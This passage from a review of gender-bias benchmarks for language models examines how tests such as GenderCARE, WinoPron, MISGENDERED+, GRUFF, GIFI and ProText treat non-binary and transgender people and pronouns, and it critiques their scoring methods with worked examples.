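Both of GenderBench's hiring tests, which account for 24,000 prompts, compare only men and women. The three tests that count the genders of characters in generated texts do the same, and Pikuliak found the most bias in creative writing. GenderBench also reuses the marital disputes by Levy and colleagues, but only those between a man and a woman, which leaves out the original study's neutral names and same-gender couples.

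Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called GenderPair as part of *GenderCARE*, a project to measure and reduce gender bias. Each prompt gives a model a word for a person and two descriptions, one negative and one positive, such as "nonbinary" with "ashamed" and "proud". The model has to choose one description and write a text with it. Of the benchmark's prompts, which number about 104,000, 39% belong to a third group for people outside the gender binary and for neutral terms.

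The third group combines several of the signals in the first table. It contains 10 words for gender identities, 23 titles, 18 pronouns and 30 neutral names, and each term appears in 498 prompts. The identity words account for 4,980 prompts, about 5% of the benchmark, while the neutral names account for 14,940. An average for the group therefore depends more on names than on words such as "nonbinary".

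The results still show why a third group matters. Tang and colleagues scored the toxicity of the generated texts from 0 to 1. In all 14 models of their main test, the male and female scores were within 0.02 of each other, but in nine of the models the third group had the highest score. The 13B version of StableBeluga scored 0.03 for both men and women and 0.07 for the third group, a difference that a male-female comparison would miss.

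However, part of that difference could come from the tool that measures toxicity. If it has learned to associate the word "nonbinary" with abuse, it will give harmless texts containing that word a higher score, as the tweet classifiers did with words for women. Tang and colleagues could check this by scoring the same texts with the identity words swapped.

When choosing between descriptions, by contrast, 12 of the 14 models chose the negative one least often for non-binary people. But each group has its own list of descriptions, such as "silly" and "intelligent" for women. A model might avoid "ashamed" more often than "silly" no matter whom it describes, so these results do not show that it treats non-binary people better. A substitution test would offer the same pair of words for every group.

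### Transgender and non-binary are different categories

A transgender person's gender differs from the one assigned to them at birth. Many transgender people are men or women, and only some non-binary people describe themselves as transgender. A test that compares transgender with cisgender people therefore measures something different from one that adds a non-binary condition.

Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026) made the comparison between transgender and cisgender people in *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, a study of seven models in English and Spanish. In one experiment, the models matched positive and negative words with either "transgender" or "cisgender". The words covered eight subjects, including appearance, risk and honesty. The bias score is

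Bias = (share of "transgender" words that are negative) + (share of "cisgender" words that are positive) − 1

If a model assigns four negative words and one positive word to "transgender", and the reverse to "cisgender", its score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A model that mixes positive and negative words equally for both groups scores zero. Most scores were above zero in both languages, although the models showed no bias when the researchers asked them about it directly.

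In another experiment, Hirsch and colleagues required the models to give a medical appointment to one of two invented patients, one transgender and one cisgender. They presented 100 pairs in both orders for each of eight medical services. The OpenAI and Gemini models gave transgender patients significantly more of the appointments for HIV tests, other sexually transmitted infections and mental health. Most models favoured cisgender patients for gynaecology and breast care. The differences shrank but did not disappear when the researchers gave both patients equally urgent symptoms.

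A male-female comparison could miss bias against transgender men because they are in the same group as cisgender men. A model could treat men and women equally on average while giving transgender men fewer gynaecology appointments than they need. Adding a non-binary condition would not reveal this problem either.

The experiment has no simple standard for equal treatment across all patients, because some of these services depend on a patient's anatomy. Preferring a cisgender woman to a transgender man for a gynaecology appointment is unfair if both need the same care, but it may be medically reasonable if he does not have the relevant organs. Results for gynaecology and prostate care are therefore easiest to interpret when both patients have the same medical need.

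### Comparisons that mix the signals

Sobhani and colleagues' finding supports a conclusion about neutral language, but it does not show how the classifiers would treat abuse of people whom a tweet identifies as non-binary. The paper's title refers to "Non-Binary Gender Identities", but the test sentences use words such as "adult", "parent" and "they", which can describe anyone.

The hate-speech and hiring studies do not contradict each other. In the hate-speech tests, neutral words gave results close to those for men, while in the hiring tests, "(they/them)" on a résumé gave qualification ratings close to those for women. The tasks and models differ, and so does the wording tested. A word such as "adult" leaves gender open, but a pronoun on a résumé gives the reader information about the candidate.

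A comparison is also unsound if it implies the gender of men and women but states the gender of non-binary people. In an invented example, a model rates a résumé 6.0 when the name is John and 6.2 when it is Jane. When the prompt states the gender instead, the ratings are 6.5 for a man, 6.7 for a woman and 6.7 for a non-binary person. The ratings for John and the non-binary person differ by 0.7, but 0.5 of that comes from stating a gender at all. When the prompt states both genders, the man and the non-binary person differ by only 0.2.

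Even the same neutral name may not be the same signal in a one-person test as in a couple, as the marital disputes suggested.

Researchers can separate most of these signals by keeping the name fixed. Jordan's résumé could have seven versions: one without pronouns, one with each of the three pronoun labels, and one with each of three statements, that Jordan is a man, a woman or a non-binary person. Comparing the version without pronouns with the "(they/them)" version would measure the effect of that label, and comparing the three statements would measure the effect of stated gender. Using all seven versions with Gerszberg and colleagues' 120 résumés and 25 names would take 21,000 prompts per question instead of 9,000.

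## Tests of singular "they" and newer pronouns

Adding "(they/them)" to a résumé tests whether a model treats a candidate differently. A more basic test is whether the model can follow the candidate's pronouns. If a text calls Aamari "xe", a model reading it should recognise that "xe" refers to Aamari, and a model continuing it should not switch to "he". Unlike choosing a salary offer, these tasks have correct answers, so researchers can score each pronoun on its own.

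A system may handle "he" and "she" equally well, because both are very common in its training texts, and still fail on other pronouns. Neopronouns such as "xe" are rare in those texts. Singular "they" is difficult for a different reason, since "they" usually refers to several people.

### Finding pronouns in real texts

GICoref, the collection of documents by and about transgender people, tests coreference resolution on texts in which singular "they" and newer pronouns occur naturally. "He" and "she" together make up only 47% of its pronouns. Cao and Daumé each marked which words in a document refer to the same person. Their annotations had an F1 of 92% when scored against each other, before they settled their differences.

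The five systems tested on GICoref had F1 scores between 32.5% and 34.3%. One of them, a neural program from Stanford, scores about 60% on a standard test. Pronouns may not explain the whole drop, because GICoref's fan fiction and magazine articles probably differ from the standard test's texts in other ways.

Cao and Daumé also measured how often each system detected that a pronoun referred to something, even if it then linked the pronoun to the wrong person. Every system detected at least 95% of the uses of "he" and "she". The average was about 90% for "they" and 13% for neopronouns, and two systems never detected a neopronoun. Weighted by how common each pronoun is in GICoref, these rates average about 78%. Judged by that average alone, the systems have a moderate weakness, but they would miss most pronoun references to a person who uses "xe".

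Cao and Daumé also took Wikipedia passages with one pronoun and two names, and asked which name the pronoun referred to. When they replaced "he" and "she" with neutral pronouns, both crowd workers and systems became much less accurate. This drop is not necessarily a sign of prejudice, because if a passage names a man and a woman, "she" usually rules out one of them, and replacing it with "they" removes that clue. A fair comparison of pronouns needs sentences in which the pronoun itself gives no clue.

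### Separating bias from inability

WinoPron, the 2024 revision of Winogender by Gautam and colleagues, keeps the original pair of sentences for each of 60 occupations but has a separate pair for each of three grammatical cases ("he", "him" and "his"). Filling the resulting 360 templates with forms of "he", "she", "they" and "xe" gives 1,440 sentences. In one template, a counselor informs a patient that "xyr qualifications were in psychology", so the pronoun refers to the counselor. The other template in the pair begins identically but mentions insurance that covers the sessions, so the pronoun refers to the patient.

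The revision also fixed problems in the original templates. Only four of the original 120 used "him", "her" or "them", and 17% needed a different verb for "they", as in "he was" and "they were". WinoPron uses verbs that work with all four pronouns. The new sentences were harder, and F1 scores fell by an average of 10 points across nine systems.

LingMess and CAW-coref, two specialised coreference systems, did well on "he" and "she" but scored close to the 50% chance level on "they" and far below it on "xe". Always choosing the same person would give a score of 50%, so a score far below that means the systems often linked "xe" to neither person. The larger versions of FLAN-T5, a language model trained to follow instructions, scored highest overall, with no large difference between pronouns. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model's training, which included coreference tasks, helped it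 generalise to unfamiliar pronouns.

A model can have the same average score for every pronoun and still get particular sentences wrong with some of them. FLAN-T5-xl, the second-largest version, was right with all four pronouns in only 55.3% of the templates. The smallest versions also had similar scores for every pronoun, but only because they were guessing.

A wrong answer can mean that a system associates a pronoun with certain jobs, or that the sentence is too hard for it. To separate these explanations, Gautam and colleagues start with the sentence pairs in which the system links the pronoun to one of the two people, rightly or wrongly. From these, they keep the pairs that it resolves correctly with at least one pronoun set, which is evidence that it can do the task. They count a failure with another pronoun as bias only in these remaining pairs. For example, if a pair is about a counselor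 and a patient, and the system links "xe" to the counselor in both sentences, it has a positive bias between "xe" and that occupation. If it chooses the patient both times, the bias is negative.

Suppose a system must decide which person "xe" refers to in each of 80 pairs of people, and it gets 45 right. Counting all 35 failures as bias would give a rate of 44%. But if the system fails on 20 of those pairs whichever pronoun is used, those failures are not specific to "xe". Excluding them leaves 15 failures in 60 pairs, or 25%.

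This rate needs to be read alongside accuracy, because it leaves out sentences in which the system doesn't link the pronoun to anyone. A system that ignored "xe" in most sentences could still have a low bias rate.

A system can also pass the method's check by guessing. Guessing has a 25% chance of resolving a pair correctly with any one pronoun, but a 68% chance of doing so with at least one of four. For any given pronoun, about 42% of the pairs that pass the check would then look biased, even though the system has no preference. This matters for SpanBERT-base, one of the two models Gautam and colleagues applied the method to. It resolved both sentences of a pair correctly only 24.3% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Gautam and colleagues attribute the low figure to strong bias, which could also produce it.

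Grammatical case affected both accuracy and bias. FLAN-T5-xl was right for 94.3% of sentences with forms such as "he", but for only 81.9% of those with forms such as "him". SpanBERT-base linked "them" to managers too often and "their" to managers too rarely. Results from a benchmark that used only one of these forms would suggest the wrong direction of bias for the other.

Bias towards one pronoun also did not mean bias against another. The larger SpanBERT model linked "her", "their" and "xyr" to bakers too often, but it had no corresponding bias against "his". Subtracting one pronoun's score from another's cannot show this pattern.

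### Reusing a pronoun that the text has stated

A program that writes about a person also has to produce the right pronoun. Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do They Understand Them?* with MISGENDERED+, an update of a 2023 benchmark. Each prompt lists a person's pronouns, then gives a sentence about that person with a blank for the pronoun. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the eleven pronoun sets when the prompt included no worked examples.

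| Model | he | she | they | xe | thon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 95.2 | 98.2 | 96.1 | 95.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2 | 94.1 | 99.1 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3 | 86.4 | 94.2 | 71.5 | 78.7 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8 | 88.8 | 64.4 | 55.7 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0 | 15.7 | 24.0 | 46.5 | 70.0 |

Qwen-Turbo is equally accurate on "he" and "she", but its accuracy is 24 points lower on "they" and 40 points lower on "thon". A benchmark that tested only "he" and "she" would give it a perfect fairness score. DeepSeek-V3's low scores probably came from misinterpreting the task, since it did badly even on "he" but reached 77.9% on "he" and 99.7% on "they" when the prompt included examples.

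The best models had improved greatly since the original benchmark, when average accuracy was 75.9% for "he" and "she", 31.0% for "they" and 7.6% for neopronouns. But the prompt lists all five forms of each pronoun, so a model only has to pick the right form. A text that uses a pronoun once and then mentions another person is a harder test.

In one text from RUFF, a 2024 benchmark by some of the researchers behind WinoPron, a technician "thought that he had been having a bad day", and the model must choose a pronoun for the technician in a later sentence. According to *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), accuracy was highest for "he", followed by "she", "they" and "xe". Adding one sentence about another person, such as a customer who slept well, reduced accuracy by 34%, although people make almost no mistakes on these texts.

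*GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) tested seven models in German with the pronouns "er" (he) and "sie" (she) and two neopronouns, "xier" and "en". Each text introduced a person with a pronoun and then added up to five sentences about someone else. Average accuracy was 67% for "er", 63% for "sie", 67% for "xier" and 23% for "en". The differences among the first three were not significant, but "en" was significantly worse. Averaging the two neopronouns would give 45%, far below the score for "xier" and far above the score for "en".

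When the German models made a mistake, they usually repeated the other person's pronoun. This is a failure to keep track of people, which can also produce wrong pronouns for men and women. Mewes and colleagues did not test reasoning models, but they cite a 2026 study of English in which those models barely beat chance when a text mentioned several people. High accuracy on MISGENDERED+ therefore does not guarantee correct pronouns in a story or a meeting summary.

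### Seven scores in one index

The *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* combines a test of pronoun use with six other measures. It covers "he", "she", "they" and eight neopronouns, although two of the measures exclude "they". Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is fairest. The table gives the results for three of the 22 models tested, all released in 2025 or earlier.

| Component | Question it tests | GPT-4o | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-2 |
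|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender diversity recognition | Does the model reuse each pronoun equally well? | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Sentiment neutrality | Does the tone stay the same when the pronoun changes? | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Non-toxicity | Does the toxicity stay the same? | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Counterfactual fairness | Does the meaning stay similar? | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Stereotypical association | Does the model spread pronouns evenly over traits, hobbies and colours? | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
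| Occupational fairness | Does it spread them evenly over jobs? | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Performance equality | Does it solve maths problems equally well with each pronoun? | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

GPT-4o had the highest average of all 22 models and Vicuna the lowest, at 0.49. Claude 4 Sonnet was the best at reusing pronouns, yet the older Claude 3 Haiku had a higher average (0.71), mainly because it did better on counterfactual and occupational fairness. The average is therefore a poor guide to which model will use "xe" correctly.

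The recognition score has a weakness of its own. Its formula divides the standard deviation of the accuracies for the eleven pronouns by their mean:

Recognition = 1 / (1 + standard deviation / mean)

A model that was right 30% of the time for every pronoun would get a perfect score of 1. A model that was right 100% of the time for "he", "she" and "they" and 70% of the time for each neopronoun would score only 0.85, even though it was more accurate for every pronoun. The accuracies for each pronoun are more informative. In most of the models, accuracy was highest for "he" and "she", followed by "they", then "xe", "ze" and "ey", and lowest for the other neopronouns.

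Even in these accuracy figures, harmless answers can count as failures. The prompts are unfinished sentences, such as one about an auditor who will read a book "by emself". GPT-4o continued it by repeating "the auditor" instead of using a pronoun, which counts as an omission but does not misgender anyone. Nearly half of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers contained no pronoun.

The two stereotype components use prompts such as "My friend is a doctor", which don't state the friend's pronouns, and count the pronouns in the model's answer. A perfect score would require "he", "she" and every neopronoun to appear equally often, but none of the models produced a neopronoun without being given one. The formula excludes "they" because models use it so often, which means a model gets no credit for choosing it, even though it is a sensible choice for a friend of unstated gender. The paper's appendix interprets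 Phi-3's score of 0.72 for stereotypical association as strong stereotyping, although by the formula it is the fairest of the 22 results.

### Adding or changing gender in a rewrite

*ProText*, published in March 2026, tests how models rewrite existing texts. A hundred English speakers from Ireland, India and the United States wrote its 640 texts, which resemble messages, emails and notes and average 66 words. Each is about a person identified by a name, an occupation, a title such as "Mrs." or a family term such as "husband". These words are stereotypically male, stereotypically female or neutral, and the text refers to the person as "he", "she" or "they", or uses no pronoun.

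The researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite each text as journalism and to make it funnier. They ran these tests in April 2025, so the results do not describe current models. A rewrite counted as an error if it added a gendered pronoun where the original had none (which the paper calls "gendering") or changed the person's gender (misgendering). Another language model identified the pronouns in the rewrites, and people reviewed the results.

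When the original used "he" or "she", fewer than 5% of the rewrites changed the person's gender. Errors were much more common when the original used "they" or no pronoun. The pronouns the models added followed stereotypes, such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor, and for neutral nouns the models chose "he" more often than "she". One original text called a Mrs. Thompson "they". GPT-4o changed this to "she" in its own sentences but kept "they" inside a quotation.

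Titles and family terms led to more errors than occupations did. *ProText* suggests that developers may have reduced bias mainly for occupations, the most common subject of existing benchmarks. Another reason may be that "Mrs." and "husband" are clues to gender. When a text never mentions a person's pronouns, "she" is a much more reasonable guess for a Mrs. Thompson than for a nurse.

The models also made heteronormative assumptions about people whose gender the text left open. When one writer looked forward to calling Kelsey "my wife", Gemini's version said that Kelsey would "make an honest man out of me". Another writer, whom Emma had just left, was described as a man with "his partner, Emma". But when a third writer announced a marriage to a woman called Joselyn, GPT-4o left the writer's gender open, using "local resident" and "their engagement". The main error rates leave out these heteronormative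 assumptions, which together with several other kinds of incidental mistake made up 2.2% of the data.

In some rewrites, singular "they" became plural, which changed one person into several but did not assign anyone the wrong gender. A journalist became "these 'journalists'", and a neighbour called Mr. Jackson, whom the writer referred to as "they", became "the Jacksons".

*ProText* allows a model to replace "he" or "she" with "they", so a model that did this for everyone could avoid all the errors *ProText* counts. The models tested made this change only when the person did not fit a stereotype or the job was neutral. For example, they replaced a florist's "his" with a form of "they". The paper acknowledges that neutral pronouns can misgender someone who has said they prefer "he" or "she", but its texts contain no such statements. It also leaves out neopronouns, partly because the models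 already handled "they" poorly.

### Pronouns are not identities

All these tests score words, but a person's gender cannot be determined from their pronouns, since people of any gender may use "he", "she" or "they". A person's pronouns can also change with the situation. Cao and Daumé mention men who go by "she" while performing in drag and "he" at other times. Cao and Daumé therefore avoid translating pronouns into gender labels, and Gautam and colleagues recommend treating pronoun bias as distinct from gender bias.

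A second task in MISGENDERED+ tests whether a model can infer gender from pronouns. The model reads a sentence, such as one that says Alex is crying and refers to Alex as "xe", and must label Alex male, female or non-binary. Tang and colleagues' answer key treats "he" as male, "she" as female and every neopronoun as non-binary, so it would label a non-binary person who uses "she" as female. GPT-4o's answers matched the key 99.2% of the time. Because the model can't answer that the gender is unknown, a perfect score would show only that it consistently matches pronouns to genders as the key does.

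"They" is even harder to interpret, because it can refer to several people, to anyone who fits a description, or to one particular person. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked people and more than 40 language model-prompt combinations to sort 174 Reddit comments by which of these meanings "they" had. Kimi K3 was the most accurate model at 94.5%, compared with 93.1% for GPT-5 and 91.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A majority vote among 48 people was 86.2% accurate, although the best individual, who sorted only some of the comments, scored 95.7%.

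Kimi K3 made most of its mistakes on "they" for one particular person, which the human participants found no harder than the plural. Even so, it was not significantly worse on these sentences than the average of the better participants. These results suggest that the best 2026 models can usually identify when "they" means one person. The results do not show whether a model recognizes that the person is non-binary, because Hartmann deliberately put "our lawyer and their trainees", where the lawyer's gender is unknown, in the same category as a sentence about Judith Butler, who uses "they".

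Pronoun accuracy measures whether a system correctly interprets and uses the pronouns a text gives for someone. This is worth measuring for people of any gender, because an error can misgender them. But using it to estimate how often a system misgenders non-binary people requires knowing how many of them use each pronoun. In an invented example, a system is right 95% of the time for "he" and "she", 60% for "they" and 10% for neopronouns. If 30% of its non-binary users use "he" or "she", 50% use "they" and 20% use neopronouns, its accuracy for the whole group is 60.5%. If 50% used "he" or "she" and 30% used "they", the same system's accuracy would be 67.5%.

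A model that uses the correct pronouns can also misgender people in other ways or treat them unfairly. In one *ProText* rewrite, Gemini called a social worker of unstated gender "the nice lady", which would be wrong for a non-binary social worker even if every pronoun were right. A model could also use "xyr" correctly throughout a job reference and still describe the candidate as less competent. Mewes and colleagues note that some non-binary German speakers prefer to be called only by name, which leaves no pronoun for a test to score.

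MISGENDERED+ and *GRUFF* also accept only one pronoun per blank, although switching between "she" and "they" is appropriate for someone who uses both. A benchmark could accept either pronoun, as long as its designers checked that readers could tell whom each one referred to.
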